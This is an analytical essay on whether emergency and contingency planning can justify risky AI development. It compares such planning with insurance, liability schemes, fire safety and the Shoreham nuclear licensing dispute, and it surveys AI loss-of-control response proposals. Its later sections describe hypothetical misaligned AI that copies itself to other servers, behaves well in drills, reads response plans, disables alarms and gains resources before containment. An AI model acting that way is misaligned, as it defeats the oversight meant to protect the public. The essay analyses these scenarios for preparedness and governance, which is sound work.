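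Häggström thinks humanity might survive because technical progress stalls, because it proves easy to give AI systems goals in line with human values, or because people stop the race to build them. He isn't willing to rely on either of the first two, so he wants a moratorium; he doesn't recommend response plans. A moratorium is prevention, which is more like banning open fires in a wooden town than insuring the houses. His point about fire insurance shows that it can be sensible to act against something that may not happen, but it doesn't show which action to take.

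The comparison also sounds most innocent when the chance of disaster is small. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. If a householder said her cooking had a 25% chance of burning down the street, her insurance would do little to reassure her neighbours.

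### Whose house burns

Liability insurance is a closer comparison than fire insurance because a release from the laboratory would mostly hurt the town. Fire insurance protects the person who buys it, while liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder harms. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually did the same, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

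Liability insurance gives the director a better argument than her first. An uninsured driver wrongs other people by exposing them to losses he can't make good, whereas a householder without fire insurance is merely imprudent. The driver has to prepare for the harm he might do before he sets out, even though he could stay at home, and nobody thinks his policy means he plans to hit someone. If the laboratory would owe the residents compensation for a release, as Hansson and Peterson's list of residual obligations suggests, it ought to make sure in advance that it can pay.

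Car insurance doesn't make it acceptable to text while driving, and it may make drivers less careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that moral hazard is typically greater when a policy covers harm to others than when it covers harm to the policyholder. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has an interest in the subject. He says that the company did not fund this research and that he finished it before joining.

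### A loss too big to pay

The threat of liability deters only a firm that could pay. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to cover the damages it would owe.

For example, a firm with $50 billion in assets might have a 1% chance this year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $0.5 billion, or 5% of the expected harm, even if the courts never make a mistake. Like the shop owner whose insurer covered half the loss, the firm is shielded from part of the harm, though it has no insurance.

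A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.25 billion. If the measure cost $1 billion, a firm that considered only its own costs would not adopt it.

A response plan looks even worse from the firm's point of view. A plan that halved the damage, to $500 billion, would also prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but it would save the firm nothing, because the firm would still lose everything it owns. The firm would gain only if the plan removed more than 95% of the damage. Otherwise its main financial reason to write a plan is to impress regulators or customers, and a symbolic plan might do that for less money.

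Compulsory insurance can correct some of this, because an insurer that charges according to risk turns a possible future loss into an annual bill for the firm. But Trout estimates that even the largest companies can't buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. If the firm bought that much at a premium equal to the expected payout, it would pay $0.2 billion on top of its $0.5 billion of expected liability, bearing 7% of the expected harm instead of 5%. The insurer would have no financial interest in the response plan either, since it would pay its full $20 billion whether the damage was $1 trillion or $500 billion.

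Trout himself doubts that inability to pay is the main problem with the biggest AI developers. He concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily survive a bill for $20 billion. Several smaller developers probably could not have done so in 2025, and he was unsure about OpenAI. This is consistent with the example, because he chose $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could cover, not as the worst that AI could do. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any company could pay, and notes that AI might help somebody release a worse virus.

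### Money and the dead

Fire insurance works well partly because money can replace most of what a fire destroys, but a payment does nothing for someone who has died. If the laboratory sold its antidotes to buy a generous liability policy, it would be better protected against lawsuits, but the residents would be in more danger.

After human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer could cover extinction. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers fees based on how dangerous their work is. The government would return the money to the industry to fund research on reducing the danger. In his 2025 paper, he admits that for extinction the fees would work as a tax on risk and would not really be insurance.

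The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes instead that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that are correlated with uninsurable ones. Trout objects that such accidents may be hard to find. If a dangerous system caused no revealing accident before a catastrophe, Weil's penalty would never apply, whereas a government could charge its fee from the start. But the government would have to estimate the danger without the evidence an accident provides. Both proposals could make developers more careful, but they would not help anyone survive a catastrophe.

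### Who inspects the plan

An insurer stands to lose its own money, so it has a reason to find out whether its customers' precautions work. It can inspect them, raise the premium, demand higher standards or refuse cover. A laboratory that writes its own contingency plan doesn't need anyone else to approve it, unless a regulator requires approval.

Insurers have sometimes judged danger better than governments. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recounts that in the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

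Whether insurance makes a firm safer depends on how careful the firm would be without it. In Trout's 2025 model, a firm that already takes the right amount of care can only get worse, because insurance gives it less to lose. But if the firm takes too little care, an insurer's demands may make it safer overall, despite moral hazard. Trout thinks AI developers take too little care. They are racing for customers, and each would pay the full cost of safety research that its rivals could copy. Many also have confident founders who have never experienced a disaster.

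He expects insurance to do the most good against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put less pressure on firms to prevent these than to make safe products. Studies of pollution broadly fit this. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have done harm in some cases and at best a little good in others, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

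Insurers can also fail badly at preventing harm, because they pay for liability rather than for harm itself, and a good lawyer may save them more money than a safety engineer. Trout describes cyber insurers that provided attacked companies with lawyers, who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with those companies to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The companies then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout answers, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

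Trout agrees that good results won't come automatically. He suggests requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The city's wooden houses stood so close together that one owner's carelessness could burn down his neighbours' homes. The mutual spread better ways of preventing fires and encouraged people to build in brick. All three authors have ties to AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist co-founded, so they stand to gain if developers buy more insurance.

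Franklin's mutual is good evidence that insurance can make people safer, but its members lived in the houses that might burn. The members of an AI mutual would be the developers. Each would want the others to be careful, since it would share the cost of their accidents, but they might all prefer a cheap safety standard. Unless the law gave the public a vote, it would have no say in that standard, even though it would bear any loss above the mutual's limit.

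A large company can also create its own insurer, known as a captive. Trout thinks a captive isn't independent enough to restrain its owner, and CSIS calls it "a balance sheet partition". The laboratory's plan has the same weakness because the laboratory wrote it. The director could hire outside inspectors, but they would have less reason to be strict than an insurer that would have to pay for a release.

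### When insurers refuse

Many insurers are preparing to avoid AI risks instead of inspecting them. CSIS cites a report in *The Information* that by April 2026 US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

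AI developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. CSIS reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million in cover, which is small compared with the lawsuits it faces. It also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure.

These refusals are only weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Insurers are reacting largely to lawsuits over matters such as copyright and defamation, and to their own ignorance of how customers use AI. They also fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. But the refusals weaken the comparison with a prudent householder. If every insurer had turned her away, she would have reason to wonder whether her house was safe, and setting money aside would not tell her. CSIS worries mainly that companies will adopt AI more slowly if they can't insure it, though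 someone who thinks they are adopting it too fast might welcome that.

Insurers find it especially hard to price disasters that nobody has imagined. Trout's case studies suggest that they do fairly well with dangers they know about, even very uncertain ones, but the attacks of September 11 and the long pandemic lockdowns caught them unprepared. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would then repeat the process.

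Terrorism insurers in the United States already do something similar. In a 2024 exercise, the government described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta and asked insurers to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

A contingency planner also has to describe a disaster in detail, so the laboratory has already done part of this work. If it gave its scenarios to independent underwriters and published their estimates, its plan would get some of the outside scrutiny it now lacks.

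### Harm on purpose

Fire insurers don't pay people who burn down their own houses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness among its tests of whether a loss is insurable, with a separate test for deliberate acts and moral hazard. An AI system's crimes could still be an accident from its developer's point of view. Trout's examples of accidents include a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

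The director who expects to cancel inspections is a harder case. She doesn't want a release, but she would cancel the inspections on purpose. An insurer that made weekly inspections a condition of cover might refuse to pay, and the residents could then lose their compensation because of her misconduct.

A response plan should cover deliberate harm, even though insurers have good reason to exclude it. An insurance payout for deliberate harm would reward the person who caused it, but giving a resident an antidote doesn't reward the director. A fund to pay her own fines would fail White's test, because it would protect her instead of the residents.

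### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring AI catastrophes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat* says that American insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), coverage now has three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers the third layer. The act also caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an international agreement, the Paris Convention, whose layers are at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from a group of states.

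This insurance is also part of the response to an accident. Trout notes that nuclear insurers are prepared to provide immediate financial relief and send emergency staff to handle claims. An evacuated family could therefore get money without first winning a lawsuit.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI. Developers alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. A cap seems to create moral hazard, because victims bear any loss above it. Trout replies that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap above the value of those assets, backed by insurance, can leave the firm with more to lose.

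In the example above, suppose the limit were $200 billion and the firm insured the $150 billion it couldn't pay itself. If the premium equaled the expected payout, the firm would pay $1.5 billion for insurance on top of its $0.5 billion of expected liability. The total, $2 billion, is four times what it faced before. Trout is therefore right that a limit can be an improvement, although the victims would still go without $800 billion. But Trout thinks commercial insurers could sell far less cover than this, so most of it would have to come from the industry or the government.

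He also argues that a limit much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less rather than take more care. He sees this as a reason to keep the limit down, since AI may bring large benefits and premiums should remain affordable. A critic who thinks developers are already doing too much would see less activity as a benefit.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* praises the nuclear scheme for making it worthwhile for utilities to invest. An opponent of nuclear power would object to the scheme for the same reason, because it would have helped create the danger it covers. An evacuation plan does the same if it enables a laboratory to get its licence.

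Reactors and AI also differ in practical ways. CSIS notes that the act covers about 100 reactors in known places under one federal regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what would count as an "AI incident".

### Sharing the cost

Friedman would make AI developers collectively liable when one of them causes more damage than it can pay for. He thinks this would encourage them to watch each other, share safety technology and perhaps form mutuals.

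For example, suppose there are five developers like the one with $50 billion in assets, and one of them causes $1 trillion in damage. Victims could recover up to $250 billion instead of $50 billion. Each of the other four would face $0.5 billion of expected liability for this one developer's catastrophe, so each would have a reason to spend money on preventing it.

A developer may be less careful if its rivals have to help pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is to make them pay only after the developer responsible has exhausted its own funds, so that it has as much to lose as before. He recognises that this could bankrupt a company that is about to make an important safety discovery, and suggests alternatives such as loans. He adds that any remaining moral hazard would harm rival developers, who could put pressure on the careless one. The public bears that harm now and has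 less influence.

This seems to be an advantage, but it depends on how the developers would divide the bill. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size unless the formula also accounted for inspections or safety records.

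Developers could also raise money from investors before a disaster. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose doing this with catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity and receive a high yearly return from the developer. If a specified AI catastrophe happened, some or all of their money would go towards the losses. Developers with better safety practices, as measured by an independent index, would pay less.

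Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The larger sum is only 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss, though Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

A bond is more secure than a company's promise to pay because the money already exists and the company can't spend it on something else. Deciding when to release the money is harder. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying when an AI system gained access to more than a set amount of resources would be faster, but that event might not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Reti and Weil suggest placing the money in escrow after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.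 Victims would still have to wait for the money, so the bond could not replace antidotes or ambulances.

### What the director can claim

The director can fairly say that stocking antidotes doesn't mean she wants or expects a release. If she compares herself with an insured driver rather than an insured householder, she can also say that the laboratory has a duty to prepare because it endangers other people. But meeting that duty doesn't justify keeping the laboratory open, just as insurance doesn't entitle an unlicensed driver to drive.

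She can't claim the trust people place in an insured business unless someone outside the laboratory has assessed the danger and stands to lose money if that assessment is wrong. She could ask several insurers what they would charge to cover a release, and on what conditions. If any agreed, she could publish the price and conditions with the evacuation map. If they all refused, she should tell the residents that too, and give the insurers' reasons.

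## The comparison with fire safety

For the laboratory's director, fire safety is a better comparison than insurance, because an extinguisher, like an antidote, reduces the harm itself instead of paying for it afterwards. It is also the clearest case of preparation that nobody finds suspicious. Schools hold fire drills every year, and parents don't see them as a sign that the teachers approve of fire. A fire exit gets people out whether lightning, a faulty toaster or an arsonist started the fire.

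Many of the fires people prepare for would be their own fault, yet preparing for them seems morally unobjectionable. Whether the same is true of the laboratory's work on antidotes depends on what makes fire safety unobjectionable and whether that also applies to the laboratory.

### Four people prepare for a fire

A cook in a block of flats keeps an extinguisher by the stove. If his kitchen burns, he will probably have caused the fire, perhaps by answering the phone while the oil was heating, but that doesn't make the extinguisher suspect. He is entitled to cook because his neighbours cook too, so each of them imposes a small danger on the others and accepts a similar one in return. His entitlement doesn't depend on the extinguisher, since the neighbours would mostly put up with a cook who had none, though they might think him careless.

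Suppose that instead of a stove, a tenant has 200 kg of fireworks, which he keeps in his spare room to sell, and he buys a hose in case of fire. Each year there is a 2% chance of a fire that would kill 20 people without the hose and 15 with it. The hose reduces expected deaths from 0.4 a year to 0.3, so the neighbours should be glad of it. But if he rented a shed in a field for the fireworks, they would no longer endanger the neighbours at all. Buying the hose answers the complaint that he has made no provision for fire, but it does not justify keeping the fireworks in the building.

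An arsonist burns down a shop to punish its owner, and brings a hose to keep the flames away from the houses next door. If he is going to burn the shop, the families next door are safer if he has the hose, and admitting this doesn't mean approving of the arson. Bringing the hose might earn him a shorter sentence, but it doesn't make the arson permissible, because the shop isn't his to burn.

A forester who burns undergrowth to prevent larger wildfires starts a fire on purpose, and people let her do it largely because she has hoses. She has the right to manage the land and the burning is useful. The main objection is that the fire might spread, and the hoses guard against that. So the fact that he starts his fire on purpose doesn't by itself explain why his hose can't justify it.

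Finally, suppose a fireworks factory on the edge of a town pays for the town's fire engine, which will also put out fires unrelated to fireworks. The town wants the jobs, the factory's sheds stand well apart, and the only serious worry left is that a fire could reach the school before the nearest other engine arrived from 40 minutes away. The council could reasonably make the engine a condition of the factory's licence. The engine would not justify moving the factory next door to the school to save on rent. Having the factory pay for the engine also creates a problem that the cook's extinguisher doesn't, because a fire chief may hesitate to condemn the factory that bought his engine.

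The preparation reduces the harm a fire would do in every case, but it can justify the activity only in some. A response plan answers the objection that too many people would be hurt if something went wrong. If that is the last serious objection, a good enough plan can make the activity acceptable. The plan does not weaken the objections that the danger is needless or that nobody had the right to impose it. So a director who relies on her antidotes still has to explain why the laboratory must keep the agent near a town.

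### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulators have had to decide how much a response plan should count towards a licence, and for years it counted for very little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 1988) recounts in a rule that its staff had paid relatively little attention to emergency planning because they assumed that safety equipment and sound management made it unlikely that anyone would need a plan. Hastie recalls that in 1975 a licence required planning outside the plant only within about three miles, and that operators had to submit only the plant's own plan. Confidence in prevention had led people to neglect response, which is the reverse of the moral hazard of planning.

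Attitudes had begun to change by 1978. According to an NRC timeline, a report that year recommended planning for a range of accidents. It proposed a ten-mile zone for protecting people from a radioactive plume and a 50-mile zone for keeping contamination out of their food. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. It ended without a general evacuation, but the NRC thought it confirmed some of the criticisms several studies had made of emergency preparations near reactors.

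In 1980 Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made emergency planning a condition of operating a nuclear plant. The commission announced that it would grant no new operating licence unless it found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. It decided against shutting down existing plants immediately, because of the effect on the country's energy supply.

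The requirement remains in force, with some exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* lists 16 standards for a plan, including a way to warn residents quickly, estimates of how long an evacuation would take, and medical care for contaminated casualties. Operators must also hold regular exercises and correct the faults they find.

### The county that would not plan

In 1965, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed the Shoreham reactor on the north shore of Long Island. According to the New York Appellate Division (1990), a state appeal court, the company expected it to cost $124 million and open in 1973. It was substantially complete by 1984, and by 1986 it had cost almost $5 billion.

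LILCO needed an evacuation plan, and it paid Suffolk County $150,000 towards preparing one, much as the fireworks factory paid for the engine. In March 1982 the county decided, on its lawyers' advice, to return the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. According to a motion by Suffolk County (1983), the county then spent about $600,000 of its own money on experts, who modelled radiation releases and traffic. They also asked school bus drivers and volunteer firemen whether they would report promptly for duty or go to their families.

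The county concluded that an evacuation could take 14 to 30 hours. Long Island is long and narrow, so people living east of the plant would have to drive past it, possibly through the plume. Many people would receive too much radiation even if they stayed indoors. In February 1983, after eight days of hearings and a visit to Three Mile Island, the legislature resolved that no local plan could protect the residents. It said that adopting one "would be misleading to the public" and that the county would not do so. The county then asked the regulator to end the licensing case, arguing that the rules required preparedness "in fact, not by illusion".

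Like the hospitals that refused to reserve beds for wounded soldiers, the county didn't want to endorse a plan it thought would fail. Its case was stronger than theirs because it had first paid experts to write the best plan they could. Its refusal might also remove the danger, since the reactor couldn't be licensed without adequate planning, whereas no hospital could stop a war. But the county was still risking its residents' safety, because if the plant opened anyway, they would live near it without a county plan.

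The regulator did not treat the county's refusal as final. The NRC recounts that a licensing board ruled that LILCO didn't need a plan approved by the local government and could try to show that people would be protected without one. But in 1985 the board denied the licence because the county's refusal made LILCO's own plan inadequate. The Commission reversed that decision in July 1986. Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987) describes these rulings. In that case, a federal appeals court upheld the county's right not to cooperate.

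The Commission reasoned that officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand, and would turn to LILCO's plan for guidance. It called this the "realism doctrine" and wrote it into its rules in 1987. The rules let a licensing board presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan. Officials can rebut the presumption, for example, by offering a workable plan of their own, but Suffolk County had said that no workable plan could exist.

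The NRC was probably right about how officials would behave, but under the doctrine their decency worked against them. They were like the mother whose son overspends because he knows she will pay his debts. The county couldn't credibly threaten to do nothing, so regulators could count on help it had refused to promise.

The doctrine is less convincing about whether that help would be enough. If an evacuation takes 14 hours because there are too few roads, willing officials can do little to shorten it on the day. The regulator accepted that a company's plan would probably protect people less well than one with full local cooperation, but held that it might still be adequate.

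LILCO's search for a radio station shows how much an emergency plan depends on other people. The company chose a local station to lead its emergency broadcasts, but the station withdrew. It then chose one in Connecticut, whose participation became doubtful, and finally one in New York City. The NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988) nevertheless resolved the remaining issues in the company's favour, after boards had heard more than 200 witnesses during the case. It dismissed the governments' arguments about the realism doctrine to penalise them for disobeying orders to disclose evidence, without settling the arguments on their merits. The Los Angeles Times' *New York Nuclear Plant Gets New Setback in License Quest* reports that an appeal board then cancelled the authorisation because some emergency planning issues were still unresolved.

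LILCO received a full licence in April 1989, but it had already agreed in February to sell the plant to the state for $1 so that the state could close it. A news agency report in the Los Angeles Times (1989) described Shoreham as the first completed American nuclear plant to shut down without generating electricity for its customers, and attributed the closure to claims that 1.3 million people could not evacuate safely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* also gives concerns about emergency planning as the main reason the plant never operated.

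The court's account is more mixed. By 1986 the emergency plan was "essentially the only impediment" to full operation, but the state's attempt to veto the licence by refusing to plan had failed. The state closed the plant under a 1986 law in which legislators blamed it for very high electricity bills, and a study found that bills would be lower with the plant closed. So the refusal to plan probably mattered most because of the delay it caused. Each month of delay cost LILCO about $30 million in carrying costs for the unused plant.

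### No workable plan, no operation

Some operators write a plan because they hope it will get them a licence. Shoreham shows that a duty to plan can also restrain them. If an operator is not allowed to start until it has a workable plan, its failure to produce one is a reason to stop.

Suppose the council lets the laboratory keep its agent only if an unannounced drill shows that the plan would prevent at least half of the deaths from a release. The drill shows that it would prevent a quarter. If the laboratory only had to have a plan, the director could promise to buy louder sirens and carry on working. Under the stricter rule, she has to send the agent away until the laboratory passes another drill. The rule gives her a strong reason to replace the sirens this week, and it gave her a reason to choose a more remote site in the first place.

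The nuclear rule is less strict than this. It sets no maximum evacuation time or radiation dose, and the regulator has said the goal is "reasonable and feasible dose reduction under the circumstances". On its own, that standard would be too lenient in the most dangerous places, because less dose reduction is feasible on a crowded island than in open country. An operating plant can also keep running with serious faults in its emergency planning for at least four months before the regulator must decide whether to act. By contrast, the regulator says a major fault in the emergency cooling system would warrant an immediate shutdown.

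Seabrook was the other plant seeking a licence at the time without full cooperation from nearby governments. The NRC reports that a court let Seabrook begin operating with some emergency planning issues unresolved, because the regulator had judged them insignificant for that plant.

The test also came very late at Shoreham, although the shape of Long Island was known before the reactor was built. Once LILCO had spent billions of dollars, it had a strong motive to insist that some plan would work. A developer can now submit complete emergency plans when it applies for early approval of a site, and the regulator must then judge them before granting that approval. This seems a much better time to find out whether people could get away.

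One objection is that the rule gives the neighbours a veto. A county that simply disliked a reactor could refuse to plan and then complain that there was no plan. Opinions can also change during construction, as in Suffolk County, whose executive had urged regulators in 1970 to license the building of Shoreham immediately. Congress let regulators consider a company's own plan partly because it didn't want to penalise the company for a local government's failure to submit one.

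This is a fair reason to distinguish a plan that can't work from one that officials refuse to sign. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because an evacuation consists largely of people helping each other. If the bus drivers went home to their own children, other children would be left waiting at school, whatever the drivers thought of nuclear power. A regulator should therefore treat the drivers' answers as evidence about whether the plan would work, but give little weight to a politician's general dislike of reactors.

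Regulators can also reward prevention by requiring less planning from safer operators. A 2023 NRC rule lets developers of small reactors and some new designs choose an alternative emergency programme that accounts for their slower accidents and smaller releases. If the zone that needs protection from a plume lies entirely within the site, the usual standards for off-site plans don't apply. This is sensible if the danger is estimated correctly, but it also gives developers a reason to underestimate it.

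### The preparedness paradox

If people prepare well for a danger and little harm follows, the danger can look exaggerated and the preparation a waste of money. This is called the preparedness paradox. For example, programmers spent years correcting software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, some people concluded that the programmers had overreacted. Similarly, if a block of flats with sprinklers goes ten years without a deadly fire, its owner may wonder why he pays to maintain them.

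The owner may be reading too much into those ten years. Suppose he thinks the building is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In a dangerous building, the yearly chance of a deadly fire is 20% without sprinklers and 1% with them. In a safe building, it is 1% either way. With sprinklers, either building has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a deadly fire, so he can't use the record to judge which kind he owns. Without sprinklers, the chance would still be 90% in a safe building but only 11% in a dangerous one. Ten years without a deadly fire would then be good evidence that the building was safe.

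But years without a serious fire don't show that the sprinklers worked, either, since a building whose sprinklers were never connected to the water could have gone just as long without one. The owner needs other evidence, such as small fires that the sprinklers put out, or the records of similar buildings without sprinklers.

The paradox is more dangerous when the risk is self-created, because whoever decides how much to prepare may profit from believing that the danger is exaggerated. After ten years without a release, the laboratory's director could cite that record to argue for larger batches, fewer inspections and a smaller stock of antidotes. The council could require her to publish every small leak, with an independent estimate of the harm it would have caused if the seals or antidotes had failed.

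### Where AI is unlike fire

An AI company might compare its emergency plans to fire extinguishers. The comparison is reasonable for some failures. If a chatbot starts giving patients the wrong doses of a drug, the company can return to an earlier version and warn its customers, and it will probably have practised on similar faults. The comparison is much weaker for a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

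Firefighters deal with fires every day, so they have a good idea of what works. AI companies have no record of catastrophes to learn from, and smaller failures may be a poor guide. Firefighters also know that a fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, and that removing any one of these will put it out. Developers have no comparably reliable list for stopping a misaligned AI system, and they might shut down one copy without knowing about another.

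A fire is also local, at least at first. Residents can see which way to run, and the next town can send its engines because it isn't burning too. Regulators can set a ten-mile emergency zone around a reactor for the same reason. It is hard to see where to set one for a system with copies running in several countries.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a fire does not adapt to the precautions against it, whereas a capable AI system might. It might behave well in drills, read its developer's response plan and disable the alarms before acting. An arsonist who has studied the evacuation map is a closer comparison. Protecting a building from him takes locks and guards as well as extinguishers, and some secrecy about where the guards are. An AI company may therefore have to keep more of its plan secret than the laboratory does, even though the public has a strong claim to know whether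 the plan would work.

Real fires constantly test fire safety plans. If one extinguisher in 50 fails, people find out and the manufacturer can change the valve. But the first real test of a plan for an AI catastrophe might be the only one. The plan is still worth writing because it could reduce the harm, but an untested plan is a poor argument for letting an AI company go ahead. A rule of "no workable plan, no operation" would make the company wait until it could show that its plan would work, provided that somebody outside the company had the power to refuse permission.

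## Contingency plans for catastrophic AI failure

AI companies and governments can prepare for a catastrophic failure by planning an emergency response to a system that has escaped control, or by promising to stop building more powerful systems if the danger becomes too great. Some researchers also want to influence how a misaligned AI would treat people if it took power. Most of the people who would suffer from a failure had no part in building the system.

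### Emergency response to loss of control

In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either very costly or impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses this definition to work out what an emergency plan can do. People need a plan for regaining control in case that is very costly, but a plan for afterwards is useless when regaining control is impossible, so they have to prevent those cases.

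Someone also has to decide that an emergency has begun. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, and developers to rehearse their responses. They also warn that a model may behave differently during tests, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

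Agreeing on a definition of loss of control will be hard. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected several in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found that they conflict. A bill from two American senators covers any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English when someone asks for French. A statement by AI researchers in Singapore covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. An emergency plan tied to the first definition would activate constantly, and one tied to the second might start too late.

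Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sort incidents by severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and does less economic damage than American agencies' threshold for a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Emergency plans are mostly useful for bounded losses of control.

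Their main advice is to give AI systems less access. For example, a system that schedules hospital appointments needs to read the doctors' calendars but not to change prescriptions. They also want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, because they expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability that a fault could lead to loss of control. Commercial and strategic competition encourages companies and governments to hand over more access, and even a well-aligned system can malfunction.

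This is plausible, but it is largely a forecast of what people will choose to do. A town deciding whether to buy generators can rely on it, but an army about to connect an AI system to its weapons can't, because its own decision affects whether the forecast comes true.

According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This grouping may be convenient for officials, but AI incidents, unlike earthquakes, can result from a company's decisions. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and Zhang and colleagues apply their main proposal to the first two. They want developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards for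 each level of danger. They say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. Prevention is worthwhile, but response and recovery plans are also needed in case it fails.

The four proposals give different people different powers:

| Proposal | Who acts | What triggers action | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Developers and governments | Criteria they have yet to agree on | Developers contain the system; governments collect reports and protect whistleblowers |
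| Stix and colleagues | Whoever decides where to use an AI system | A high-stakes use, such as critical infrastructure | Limit what the system can reach and do |
| Zhang and colleagues | Developers, under rules set by regulators | A test that reveals a dangerous capability | Apply the safeguards promised for that level |
| Gruetzemacher | Automatic switches, or increasingly senior officials | The type and severity of the incident | Isolate a system, cut networks or, at worst, shut off power |

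Gruetzemacher is the most specific about what should happen once an emergency begins. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than anyone can follow, from cases in which a system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. Against a hostile system, he recommends increasingly drastic steps, ranging from measures that affect at most one data centre to shutting down critical infrastructure, including electricity. More drastic steps would need approval from more senior officials, and officials would keep each step in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

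Shutting off the power could itself kill many people. Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for each step at roughly the damage the step would do. Officials would also have to allow for false alarms. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10,000 people but would save one million if the alarm were real. It would reduce expected deaths only if the alarm had more than a 1% chance of being real. If hospitals bought generators and towns stored food, so that a shutdown would kill only 2,000, the required chance would fall to 0.2%.

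Gruetzemacher counts this as an advantage of resilience, because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if it does less harm. This helps if they would otherwise hesitate too long. But if they shut off the power at every alarm with a 0.2% chance of being real, on average 499 of every 500 shutdowns would be mistakes, and the 500 together would kill as many people as the one justified shutdown saved. So preparing for the side effects of a response can make people too quick to respond, much as preparing for a disaster can make them too willing to risk it.

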